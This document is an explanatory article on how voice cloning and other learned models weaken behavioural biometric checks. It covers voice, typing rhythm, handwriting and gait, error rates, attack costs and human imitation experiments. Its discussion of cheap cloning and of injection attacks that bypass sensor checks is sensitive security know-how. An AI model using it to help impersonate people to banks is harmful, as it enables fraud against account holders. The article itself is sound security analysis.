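# How machine learning weakens security checks based on personal traits such as voice, typing, handwriting and gait

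## Personal traits as proof of identity

Authentication is the process of checking that a person is who they claim to be. Most systems require something the person knows, such as a password, or something the person holds, such as a phone or a bank card. Biometric systems measure the person instead. Some, such as fingerprint readers, measure the body. Others measure habits, such as typing rhythm, the movement of the pen in a signature, or the way someone walks. Habits used to recognise people are called behavioural biometrics. Speech depends on both habit and the shape of the throat and mouth. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's manual on logging in to government systems, gives mouse movements and the angle at which a person holds a phone as further examples of behavioural biometrics.

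Checks based on personal traits are convenient because people don't forget their own voice, and a system can time their typing on an ordinary keyboard without any extra effort from them. But the checks protect an account only if other people cannot easily reproduce the trait. Machine learning models trained on recordings now generate speech, typing and handwriting that imitate a particular person's. Estimating how much protection remains requires knowing what the checks measure and what their published error rates count.

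### Checking a voice

When a caller gives a customer's name, a bank's computer can check whether the caller's speech matches its stored numerical summary of that customer's voice. This one-to-one comparison is called verification. Identification is the search for the owner of an unknown voice among everyone on file.

Long before a customer calls the bank, engineers train a neural network on recordings of thousands of people. The network learns to convert speech into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is nearly the same each time one person speaks but different for different people. Ideally, the microphone, room, background noise and language do not affect the embedding. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, trained such a network on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. The customer does not have to be one of them, because the network learns what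 separates voices in general and can then distinguish new ones.

The customer then enrols by saying a few sentences. The network turns each sentence into an embedding, and the system stores the average of these embeddings under her name. *CBW* (2025) calls this average a voiceprint. The general term for a stored numerical summary of a trait is template.

When somebody later phones and claims to be her, the system computes an embedding of the new speech and scores its similarity to the template. The usual score is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of numbers as directions in space and measures how closely they line up:

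similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. The short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have many more entries.

In the last step, the system accepts the caller as the customer if the score exceeds a threshold that the bank set in advance. Otherwise, it rejects the caller or passes the call to a member of staff. No step tests whether a live person is speaking, so a bank that wants to know has to add a separate check.

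### Typing, signatures and gait

A computer can record which key a person presses, when the key goes down and when it comes up. Software uses these times to calculate the hold time, from a key's press to its release, and the flight time between one key and the next. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) distinguishes four versions of flight time, depending on whether timing starts and stops on a press or a release. Some systems compare repeated entries of one fixed phrase, usually a password, while others analyse whatever the person writes. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes using typing patterns to check a person's identity while they write an email or sit an online test, to add a layer of security to a password, and to link several accounts to one malicious user.

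Handwriting has a much longer history as proof of identity. *Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba* (Li and Yang, 2026) mentions its use in contract signing and payment authorisation, and separates two kinds of signature verification. Offline verification works from a finished image, such as a scanned form. Online verification records the movement of the pen or finger on a tablet or phone, and Li and Yang regard it as the more reliable. The system in *GAFSV-Net* (Singhal and Sundaram, 2026) extracts the speed of the pen, the rate at which its pressure changes and the direction of travel. Much as in the voice procedure, a network converts these measurements into an embedding, and the system compares it with the average of the writer's reference signatures and applies a threshold.

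Gait is the way a person walks. A system can measure it from video or from the motion sensors in a phone the person carries. Investigators have used gait to compare a suspect with a figure on security footage, where the face may be too small or dark to recognise. Checks based on a phone's motion sensors have stayed mostly in research. They are attractive because the phone could keep confirming its owner's identity without the owner having to do anything.

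### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Two samples from one person never match exactly. A customer may have a cold, call from a noisy street or speak in a hurry. Any threshold for accepting a match therefore produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it rejects.

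An invented example shows the trade-off between the two. Ten comparisons of customers with their own templates give the scores 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.49. Ten comparisons of other people with those templates give 0.62, 0.55, 0.51, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.08.

| Threshold | Wrong people accepted (FMR) | Right people rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
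| 0.40 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.57 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.65 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also more customers. At 0.57 both error rates are 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like to quote it because it summarises a system's accuracy in one number, where lower is better. To find it, as *Enkidu* (2025) describes, an experimenter scores many pairs of recordings, each labelled as one speaker or two, calculates both error rates at every possible threshold and picks the threshold where they differ least. Systems in use tend to have stricter thresholds. Temoshok and colleagues explain that designers usually favour a low FMR because a wrongly rejected customer can often try again or log in another way.

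A stricter threshold rejects more genuine samples, and the EER doesn't show how many. In the typing competition that Stragapede and colleagues run, on data from more than 185,000 people, the best EER was 3.33% for desktop keyboards and 3.61% for phones. At a threshold that let through only 1% of impostors, the lowest rejection rate for genuine samples was 11.96% on desktops and 17.44% on phones.

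Error rates also depend on the test conditions. In that competition's data, each participant typed all their sentences on one device in one session. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 short passwords every week for eight weeks and tried four matching methods. When the template and the new sample came from the same week, the EER was 14.6% to 27.2%, depending on the method. When they were seven weeks apart, it was 25.5% to 37.1%. A short password provides few keystrokes to measure, and typing habits change over time, so an operator has to renew the templates or accept more errors.

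Voice systems do far better. Borodin and colleagues report an EER of 0.35% on VoxCeleb1, a public benchmark of recorded speech, using only four seconds of each recording. When they degraded the recordings in 26 ways, including with noise and telephone compression, the EER rose to 1.99%. They add that a rate under 1% on this benchmark does not prove that a system will be robust outside it.

### What an ordinary error rate leaves out

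Nobody in the voice and typing experiments above was trying to deceive anybody. To measure the FMR, experimenters take a sample from one person and score it against another person's template. The person who gave the sample is a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own trait under another person's name without trying to imitate them. Stragapede and colleagues picked their impostor samples at random from other typists, half of them from the target's sex and age group and half from a different one. Parkinson and colleagues used their other participants as impostors, who typed the right password in their own rhythm. An FMR from such data measures how often a stranger would pass by luck. It gives little information about active impersonation, a deliberate attempt by a person or a machine to reproduce the target's trait.

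The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets out how this industry body certifies the biometric parts of login devices. It notes that the false accept rate, which is the FMR measured over a whole login transaction, concerns an attacker who makes no effort beyond using their own trait, and that a buyer cannot use it to judge how well a device resists a dedicated attack. Temoshok and colleagues give the same problem as their first reason for allowing biometrics only a limited role.

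In the invented example, the FMR at a threshold of 0.65 was zero. If five people play the system good imitations that score 0.58, 0.67, 0.71, 0.76 and 0.83, it accepts four of them. The FMR is still zero, because the experiment that produced it contained no imitations. The bank could stop all five by raising the threshold to 0.85, but the system would then reject eight of the ten genuine samples.

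Signature research is an exception, because forgery is an old problem there and experimenters have long collected forgeries on purpose. *Graph-Based Offline Signature Verification* (2019) gives the customary definitions. In a random forgery, the forger does not know the target's signature and writes their own, which makes them a zero-effort impostor. In a skilled forgery, the forger knows the genuine signature and usually has time to practise it, which is active impersonation by hand. *Online Handwritten Signature Verification Based on Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* (2025) reports results for both on a dataset of Chinese signatures, using four reference signatures. The lowest EER was 1.26% against random forgeries and 5.94% against skilled ones. The first figure alone would make the system look much more secure than it is, and even the second comes from human forgers with limited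 practice.

### How an attack reaches the system

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake or replayed trait to the sensor, for example by playing a cloned voice to a phone. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, so that a generated recording seems to come from the microphone. Software that detects traces of a loudspeaker can't catch an attack that doesn't use one, so the operator also needs some assurance that the data came from a genuine sensor. The two attacks are harder to distinguish on an ordinary phone call, because the caller owns the microphone.

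Evaluators count presentation attacks separately from zero-effort impostors and allow a much higher error rate for presentation attacks. At the highest of the FIDO Alliance's levels for login devices, a product must accept fewer than one zero-effort impostor in 10,000. It may accept up to 7% of attempts with each kind of fake that the laboratory tries, a limit 700 times as high.

Even that second figure covers only a fixed set of fakes. The laboratory selects six kinds from one level of difficulty and eight from a higher one, and measures how many of each get through. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response, can study a product that stops all fourteen kinds and look for another kind that it misses. A rate from a fixed set therefore tends to understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

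### Distinctive traits and secret ones

A voice is distinctive, in that measurements of it differ fairly reliably from one person to the next, but it is not secret. Everyone the customer talks to hears it, and strangers can hear it in online videos. Temoshok and colleagues state that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since others can photograph a face or take a fingerprint from an object someone has touched. Habits are also easy to observe. People leave their signatures on letters and contracts, cameras film them as they walk, and websites can time their keystrokes. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland collected the typing data for Stragapede and colleagues' competition this way, with the participants' consent.

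A password stops protecting an account once somebody else learns it, but a distinctive trait can be widely known and still protect one, as long as it is hard to imitate. Most people can describe a friend's voice, but few can imitate it well enough to pass. Behavioural biometrics were therefore secure because imitation took a lot of work, which an attacker had to repeat for every new target.

A person can do little once somebody has made a good copy of one of her traits. A bank can cancel a stolen card, and a customer can change a password, but she cannot change her voice. Protected templates transform the numbers stored for a trait so that an operator can cancel a stolen template and derive a new one from the same trait. Temoshok and colleagues note that few such products are available. These products would help mainly against theft of the template, because a cloned voice passes through the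 same microphone and transformation as the real one and should match the new template about as closely as it matched the old.

A person whose signature or typing pattern has been copied can partly replace it by adopting a new signature or choosing a new password, which brings a new sequence of keys. But typing habits carry over from one text to another. The sentences in the competition differed from sample to sample, and the best systems still told the typists apart with an equal error rate below 4%. An attacker who had captured someone's typing rhythm from one text would probably have much of what they needed to imitate it in another.

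## Why imitation was expensive and what learned models change

Many people neglect basic security and never lose money to a criminal, largely for economic reasons. Herley (2016) argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal who wants money attacks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. That cost includes finding a suitable victim and turning access into cash. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam. An attack that takes separate work for each victim is not scalable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

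Imitating a voice or a signature used to take separate work for each target. A mimic had to collect samples of one person's voice or handwriting and practise, and most of that work was useless against the next target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that an attacker who spends effort on each user has to target only the few whose accounts are worth far more than average. A check that a skilled mimic could beat for a few hundred dollars therefore still protected most customers.

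### The cost of one more target

The argument about learned models rests on a simple formula:

cost per target = fixed cost / number of targets + marginal cost

An imitator's fixed cost is what they spend once, however many people they imitate, and their marginal cost is what they spend on each person. A human mimic has a modest fixed cost, the time it takes to learn the craft, and a high marginal cost.

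A learned model, by contrast, needs a lot of data for training but little to imitate each new person. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained on more than five million hours of speech, or over 500 years of continuous audio. Once trained, the model can imitate a new voice from a three-second sample.

The table below compares the two patterns. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of about $0.73 per speaker for one commercial cloning service, which the table uses as the model's marginal cost. The other figures are invented: $2,000 for the mimic to learn the craft, $500 of skilled labour per target, and $1 million to train the model.

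| Number of targets | Cost per target, mimic | Cost per target, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $1,000,001 |
| 100 | $520 | $10,001 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $101 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $1.73 |

With these figures, the model becomes cheaper after about 2,000 targets. An attacker usually doesn't need that many, because someone else has already paid the fixed cost. Companies train speech models for assistants and other ordinary products, and the Qwen team released its model under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. The attacker then pays only the marginal cost and the cost of getting the software running.

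Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a similar argument about cyberattacks in general. Attackers almost always had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and putting very little into each of millions. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to remove that choice by letting attackers tailor an attack to each victim with little effort. Cloning a voice is one way to tailor an attack.

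### When an attempt pays

An attempt is worth making when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose an imitation has a one in two chance of passing the check. If each attempt takes $500 of skilled labour, the attacker must gain more than $1,000 from a success to profit on average. If an attempt costs $0.73, the gain only has to exceed $1.46. An account holding $800 is therefore worth attacking with the cloning service but not with a skilled mimic.

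The $500 and the one in two chance are assumptions. The chance is plausible for voices, since clones in Hong and colleagues' experiment passed a verification model in 43% to 83% of attempts, depending on the cloning system. But those systems were open-source, and the experiment didn't test the service that costs $0.73. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact chance. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, an attacker using the service would still profit on average from any gain above $73. Attackers can also tolerate failure more easily than banks can. Carlini and colleagues point out that if one attempt in ten fails, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value.

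The example so far counts only the price of the imitation, but a fraud has other costs. Suppose an attacker spends another $200 per attempt on finding a customer with money, learning the account details that the bank also asks for, and moving the money out. The gain needed to make a fraud worthwhile is then $1,400 with the mimic and about $401 with the service. The service cuts the price of the copy by more than 99%, but it cuts the gain needed by only about 71%.

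Moving the money out is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley notes that a mule can be used only once or twice, and that the supply of mules limits the business of stealing bank passwords more than the supply of passwords does. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a paper on software that poses as a victim to waste scammers' time and gather information about them, simulated a scam campaign with 50 mule accounts. Making conversations up to eight times cheaper and contacts up to eight times more numerous sped up the campaign, but the number of mule accounts still limited it.

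Criminals have not always had to pay much for human labour. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether language models will run an online marketplace scam, cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminals forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to work in online fraud. Coerced workers can hold conversations at a scale that would be unaffordable if they were paid wages. But few of them could sound like a particular bank customer, so forced labour did not make voice imitation cheap.

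### What one more voice requires

Hong and colleagues compare six voice-cloning systems by how much speech they need from the target and how much time or money it takes to clone each new voice. Five of the systems turn text into speech, and the sixth makes a recording of one person sound like another. Three are open-source systems that users can run on their own computers, and the other three are paid services.

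| Kind of system | Speech needed from the target | Time or price per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, text to speech (2 systems) | 0.5 to 5 minutes | about 10 minutes to 2 hours |
| Open-source, one voice converted into another (1 system) | 10 to 30 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Commercial, text to speech (3 services) | 0.5 to 30 minutes | about $0.73 to $645 |

The most expensive service costs almost 900 times as much as the cheapest, and more than the $500 assumed for the mimic. An attacker would choose the cheapest system that works well enough, so the low end of each range matters most, but it is also the least tested. In their own experiment, Hong and colleagues gave the open-source systems 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 people, so the acceptance rates don't show how well those systems work with half a minute of speech.

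Before 2018, systems typically needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech to imitate a voice outside their training data well, according to *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The Qwen model needs three seconds, several hundred times less. The model in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) was trained on 6.1 million hours of speech and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Such models need no further training for a new voice, which removes most of the two hours in the table.

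### The symmetry argument

The sample needed to imitate someone is probably small for any trait that a machine can check. A bank's voice check works only if the few sentences a customer says when she enrols contain enough information to distinguish her from other people. Anyone with a similar recording has much the same information, and a model that has learned from many people how voices differ may be able to use it to generate new speech in her voice. The same reasoning applies to typing, handwriting and gait.

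In 2018, Jia and colleagues used a speaker-verification network to clone voices. They trained the network on 36 million recordings of 18,000 people, then used its embeddings to control which voice a separate speech generator, trained on about 1,200 people, produced. With about five seconds of a stranger's speech, the system could generate new sentences in a similar voice. Listeners rated the likeness at 3.28 out of 5 on one set of recordings, where two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67. The researchers also reported that the clones were easy to distinguish from real voices.

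Developers of voice cloning systems now use speaker verification models to measure their progress. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) scores clones by the cosine similarity between embeddings from such a model, the same calculation a bank would use. Clark and colleagues use a similar score, from 0 to 100, to evaluate cloning systems on 55 sets of recordings. Other genuine recordings of a person scored 73.8 on average against the reference clip, and clones from the two best systems scored 83.1.

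By that measure, a clone is closer to the clip than the person's own other recordings are. Part of the lead probably comes from the clip's room and microphone, which a clone can reproduce along with the voice. The lead should shrink against a bank's template, which comes from other recordings. It disappeared in the 20 sets of everyday recordings, where genuine speech scored 79.3 and the best clones 77.8. But a clone that scores almost as high as the real person is still a problem for a system that decides by similarity alone.

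*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) models the problem as a mathematical game. An attacker has m samples of a person's trait, and the system demands n samples from anyone who claims to be that person. If m is at least n, the attacker can submit real samples, and no rule for accepting or rejecting them can distinguish the attacker from the real person better than a coin toss. If m is smaller than n, the attacker has to generate more samples than they have seen, and the system has a chance of detecting the attack.

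Suppose, for example, that a woman holds down the E key for 100 milliseconds on average, but the one keystroke an attacker has captured lasted 95. If the system requires 20 keystrokes, the attacker's best guess is to centre them all on 95, while hers will average close to 100. A system with a good template can detect the gap, and the more keystrokes it requires, the easier the gap is to distinguish from ordinary variation. The attacker's estimate for each additional key or feature has its own error. For measurements that follow a bell curve, Mor and colleagues proved that the system's accuracy rises with the number of samples it requires and the number of features in each.

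This result helps some checks much more than others. A bank that checks a caller's voice asks for a few seconds of speech, and anyone who has given a talk online has published many minutes of it. Asking for a particular sentence would stop an attacker from replaying an old recording, but a cloning model can generate that sentence in the caller's voice. Software that monitors someone's typing all day requires far more than an attacker could learn from one leaked message.

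Mor and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of faces, where the impostor had one leaked image and had to present five. A standard face matcher was right 99.8% of the time when the impostors were strangers, but only 52.6% of the time when they used generated images, barely better than guessing. A network that the researchers had trained against an imitator did better on generated images, at 82.2%, but worse on strangers, at 89.7%.

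### Where the symmetry may fail

People can recognise hundreds of voices but imitate hardly any, which suggests that recognising is easier than generating. Current systems provide some evidence for this. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners pairs of clips with the same words, one from a real meeting and one cloned, and asked which was real. Listeners chose the Qwen model's clones 27.0% or 35.6% of the time, depending on how the model received the voice sample; 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. The clones matched the usual pitch of men's and women's voices but drifted from the particular speaker's pitch.

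These listeners had an easier task than a bank does. They heard both clips side by side and noticed things such as missing background noise. A verification system gets one caller's voice and measures only resemblance, so an imitator has to reproduce only what it measures. Software was not reliably better at spotting the clones either. A publicly available detector flagged the Qwen model's clones more often than genuine recordings in only one of eight comparisons. It was trained on fakes made for a 2019 competition, so a newer detector might do better.

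A more promising objection is that some signals never appear in public recordings. A video of someone signing a contract doesn't record the pressure of the pen, and a recorded call doesn't reveal the angle at which the caller holds her phone. In Mor and colleagues' terms, the attacker has no samples of these features. But this protects people only while the data stay private. Apps can record how a phone moves, and a company that stores such measurements can lose them in a breach. A model trained on many writers might also estimate pressure from the visible speed and shape of the strokes, though only experiments can show how accurately.

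Someone also has to perform a copied pattern. A generated typing rhythm is a list of times, and a person would struggle to hit each key within a few milliseconds of them. For a generated gait, someone has to walk that way past the camera. This is a real obstacle where the operator controls the sensor, as at a building's entrance. It is much weaker when people log in from their own devices, where an injection attack can feed the generated data straight into the system without any performance. It hardly exists for voices, since a loudspeaker can play any recording.

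### What would show that the cost had collapsed

Experiments are needed to determine how easy a given trait is to imitate, because the formula and the symmetry argument can't settle it. Those experiments have to test the things that made imitation difficult.

An imitation should work from a small sample that a stranger could realistically get, such as a minute of public speech or a few typed sentences. If a study gives the model hours of recordings from each target, the attack still takes a lot of work to repeat on each new person, even if every imitation passes.

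Imitation should also need no skill. When university engineers succeed, they show that imitation is possible, but an ordinary criminal may not be able to repeat it. Consumer products are a better test. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined voice cloning products from six companies in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four did not take basic steps to stop people cloning a voice without permission.

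The targets should be people whose data was not used to train the model. If the developer has to train on each target, that work must be repeated for every new person. The likeness can be much weaker for people outside the training data. In Jia and colleagues' test, it was rated 3.28 for those speakers and 4.22 for speakers in the training data.

Finally, the imitation should succeed against systems in use. Hong and colleagues attacked a verification model they had trained themselves on public recordings, set to accept one stranger in 10,000. A bank may use a different model, hear the caller over a poor phone line, ask further questions and lock the account after a few failures. Each of these lowers the chance of success in the second formula, so a laboratory test that leaves them out will overestimate what an attacker can earn.

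## Experiments with people imitating other people

Before software could imitate a particular person, researchers measured how hard imitation was by asking volunteers to try it. The main experiments, from 2006 to 2013, measured how long a mimic needs for each target and how often the copy passes, both of which had to be assumed in the cost example.

### Forging handwriting

For *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006), Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti collected 11,038 handwriting samples from 50 people on tablet computers. To protect privacy, they had participants write two-word phrases such as "crisis management" instead of signatures. Their verifier measured 15 features of each sample's shape, such as its width and slant, and 21 features of the pen's movement. It stored each writer's normal range for every feature and accepted a new sample if only a few features were out of range.

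About two weeks later, the same people each forged 17 samples of other people's writing. They worked first from a still image and then from a real-time replay of the pen's movement. The researchers picked nine participants who had forged better than average, three each for cursive, block and mixed handwriting. They told these nine what such systems measure and gave them about two hours to practise and forge 15 more samples.

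| Source of the forgeries | EER |
|---|---|
| Other people's ordinary writing of the same phrase | 5.5% |
| Forgers who saw a still image | 6.0% |
| Forgers who watched a replay | 7.9% |
| Nine selected forgers after instruction and practice | 20.6% |

Each row uses a different threshold. An operator who read only the first row would expect about one error in 18. The operator would have to reject one genuine sample in five to limit the nine selected forgers to one success in five.

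An operator might instead keep the threshold that balanced the errors for the forgers who watched replays. At that threshold, the nine forgers' success rate per attempt rose by 47 percentage points for mixed writing, 34 for block and 18 for cursive between their first and second sessions. Talent can't explain the rise, because the same nine people made both sets of forgeries. The second session also included more of the easiest targets, but evening out the mix lowered the EER only from 20.6% to 20.0%.

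Seeing the target's writing helped much less than practice did. At some thresholds, the ordinary handwriting of people with a similar style passed more often than deliberate forgeries, apparently because concentrating on the copy made the forgers write unnaturally. Forgers had the most trouble with timing. Even after watching the replay, they missed the right range for total writing time 74 percentage points more often than the real writers did, compared with 30 points for the width of the writing.

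Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose report in *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics* that the nine forgers made 14 attempts on average and replayed the original five times. One of them wrote a single phrase 106 times before he was satisfied. All 15 phrases still took only one to two hours, or four to eight minutes each. This labour would cost far less than the $500 per target in the cost example. But the forgers started with a recording of the target's pen writing that exact phrase, and the researchers had tested 50 people to find these nine.

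### Copying a typing rhythm

In *I can be You*, Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013) had 84 people imitate how one of ten others typed an eight-character password. Some typed an easy password, "serndele", and the rest a harder one, "ths.ouR2". Everyone first typed the password 200 times in their own rhythm. A week later they practised for 30 to 45 minutes. After each try, the screen showed how their hold times and the gaps between key presses differed from the target's average.

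| Password | Own rhythm, no imitation | All tries while practising | Best 20 tries in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24% accepted | 47% | 63% |
| Hard | 20% accepted | 29% | 42% |

The last column overstates the imitators' improvement because it compares their best run with everything they typed beforehand. Tey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that early tries are experiments and later ones may reflect boredom. The column for all tries is more cautious, and in it the rise for the hard password was small enough to be due to chance.

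The researchers then invited back 14 people who had imitated well and seemed keen. This time the imitators had the target's full template, including how much each timing normally varied. They were offered a bonus and had up to two hours. In their best runs, the system accepted 99% of attempts, and nine of the 14 reached their peak within 20 minutes. Tightening the threshold would not have solved the problem. For one target, the equal error rate against the trained imitators was 70%, meaning that the threshold that made the two kinds of error equally common would have accepted 70% of the imitators' attempts and rejected 70% of the target's own.

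In an earlier experiment, which Tey and colleagues cite, 21 participants narrowed the gap to their target's typing rhythm by only 9.7%, and the researcher concluded that typing rhythm combined with a password could be very secure. Tey and colleagues had more participants and gave them more specific feedback. Their result suggests that the earlier volunteers were limited by their instructions rather than by their physical ability.

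But their verifier was weak, accepting at least a fifth of the attempts by people who were not imitating anyone. The researchers had also left out a timing measure used in the best version of the method, because they thought it would confuse imitators. The method's developers had reported a false accept rate of 1.89% with that measure and 5.59% without it. A better verifier would probably have accepted fewer attempts at the start, and it might have been harder to learn to fool.

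The 14 imitators also had information that a thief might not get. Tey and colleagues simulated an attacker who had captured ten samples of someone typing a password. The attacker estimated average timings to within 10% of the true value 74% of the time, but estimated how much the timings varied that accurately only 21% of the time. In the first round the imitators knew only the averages, so that round is the better guide to how well an attacker with a few captured samples would do.

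### Good mimics and easy targets

After practice, 56 of the 84 typists did better than when they typed naturally, 12 did the same and 16 did worse. Tey and colleagues mostly failed to find what made a good imitator. Typing speed, consistency and tries per minute made no measurable difference. The researchers could not explain why the system accepted 63% of the men's best runs and 42% of the women's.

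One woman, typing in her own rhythm without any practice, passed as her assigned target more than 80% of the time. Tey and colleagues estimate that a team of 84 people attacking ten valuable accounts would contain about one such natural match. That may be too low, because each participant faced only one of the ten targets, while a team that tried every member against every account would have 840 pairs instead of 84. A single case is weak evidence for any rate, but it shows how an attacker could benefit from choosing whom to impersonate.

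Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose (2007), in *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security*, found that certain writers were easy to forge and that some people were significantly better forgers than others. Belem de Oliveira and Guest, in *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy*, showed forgers their match scores, and the forgers got better at imitating simple signatures. A person with a simple signature therefore gets less protection than the system's average error rate suggests.

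### Walking and speaking like someone else

People found another person's walk harder to copy. *Performance and Security Analysis of Gait-based User Authentication* (Gafurov, 2008) describes a first experiment in which 22 people wore a motion sensor at the hip. The equal error rate (EER) for ordinary walking was about 16%. Imitators had limited time to study a target's walk and limited attempts to copy it, and imitation gave them no advantage. In *Spoof Attacks on Gait Authentication System*, Gafurov, Snekkenes and Bours (2007) repeated the test with 100 people and 760 recorded walks. The EER for ordinary walking was about 13%, and brief imitation again did not reliably help.

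The same researchers found that impostors did better by choosing a target who already walked like them than by imitating someone's walk. When each impostor's normal walk was compared only with that of the most similar enrolled person, the risk of a false match became serious. Knowing the target's sex also helped. Among the 100 participants, the system accepted impostors of the same sex as the target significantly more often than impostors of the other sex.

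Longer training gave mixed results. Stang's *Gait analysis* (2007) involved 13 volunteers who, according to Gafurov, had 15 attempts at matching each of five walks recorded by one person, one natural and four deliberately odd. They never saw the person walk, but they saw graphs of their own attempts and a score for each. The results suggested that practice improved their imitation, but with only one target, it was unclear how well they could learn to imitate other people.

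Mjaaland (2010), in *The Plateau*, trained imitators extensively and found that their progress reached a physical limit. They could adopt simple details of another person's walk, but when they changed several things at once, their walk tended to become uneven and mechanical. The attack succeeds only if the imitator's best attempt is close enough to the target's walk to fall within the system's threshold, so a system with a loose threshold may accept an imitator who has stopped improving.

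Other researchers used equipment to overcome the limits of imitating a person's walk by eye. Kumar, Phoha and Jain (2015), in *Treadmill attack on gait-based authentication systems*, introduced the use of a treadmill, which can hold a walker to a set speed. That study covered one type of motion sensor and a fixed set of features, so Kumar, Isik and Phoha (2020), in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*, extended the tests to phones that use one or more sensors.

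*Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023) tested an attack that does not start from a particular target. Nine people of different builds walked at varying speeds, step lengths, step widths and heights of thigh lift, which produced 178 distinct patterns. The researchers tried every pattern against many verification models, and the change in error rates led them to question the belief that gait measured by motion sensors is the hardest trait to fake. An attacker could record such a collection once and use it against many targets, much as one trained model can imitate many voices. But someone still has to reproduce the chosen walk while carrying the phone, and nine walkers are too few to show how much of the population such a collection would cover.

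Impostors can fool cameras that recognise people by their outline without any skill at imitating a walk. *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks*, by researchers at universities in China, Finland and Britain, describes an earlier experiment of theirs in which impostors fooled such a system by copying the target's clothes and by picking a target of similar build.

Anatomy also limits how well people can imitate voices. A performer can learn someone's accent, phrasing and rhythm, but a voice's resonances depend largely on the size and shape of the throat and mouth, which practice can change only a little. Listeners may recognise a celebrity impression from an exaggerated accent and a few catchphrases, but a verification network also measures qualities that the performer cannot control. The people most likely to succeed are therefore probably those who already sound like the target, such as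 close relatives. Their resemblance to one bank customer does not help them impersonate others.

### Conditions that real attackers would not share

These experiments were small, and the most striking results come from the fewest people. Nine forgers produced the 20.6% EER for handwriting, and 14 typists produced the 99% acceptance rate. Researchers chose both groups for their ability, which is reasonable for testing what a capable attacker could do, but the results give little information about an average one.

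The imitators also had a lot of help, including clean recordings of their targets made on the same kind of equipment as the test. Ballard and colleagues' forgers could rewrite a phrase as often as they liked and submit only the attempt they thought best, and Tey and colleagues' typists could fail hundreds of times without locking an account. A bank would stop both groups after a few failures. But an attacker who had stolen a template could practise privately against a copy of the verifier and approach the bank only when ready.

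In other respects the conditions made imitation look harder than it would be for a criminal. The typists earned $8 a session before bonuses, and the forgers competed for small prizes such as gift certificates. Few participants trained for more than a couple of hours. People who expected to empty a bank account would presumably work harder, and they could choose both the mimic and the target.

The verifiers were simple by current standards. Ballard and colleagues' system counted features that were out of range, and Tey and colleagues' added up the differences from a person's average timings. A modern neural network tells strangers apart much better but, like the face matcher that Mor and colleagues tested, may still fail against imitators. The old acceptance rates can't be used to predict how well a trained mimic would do today.

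The gap between strangers and imitators within each experiment is better evidence than the rates themselves, because both groups were tested against the same verifier. With imitators, the EER for handwriting nearly quadrupled, and the acceptance rate for the easy password about doubled even when the researchers counted every practice attempt. By 2013, there was published evidence for at least two traits against using zero-effort error rates as a measure of security.

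The same experiments gave operators a reason not to worry much about attacks on ordinary customers. At the pace of the nine forgers in Ballard and colleagues' study, one person would need 33 to 67 years of full-time work to forge a phrase from each of a million people. Practice made forgers better in general, but each new phrase still took several minutes, and a typist who had learned to imitate one person's rhythm had to start from scratch with the next.

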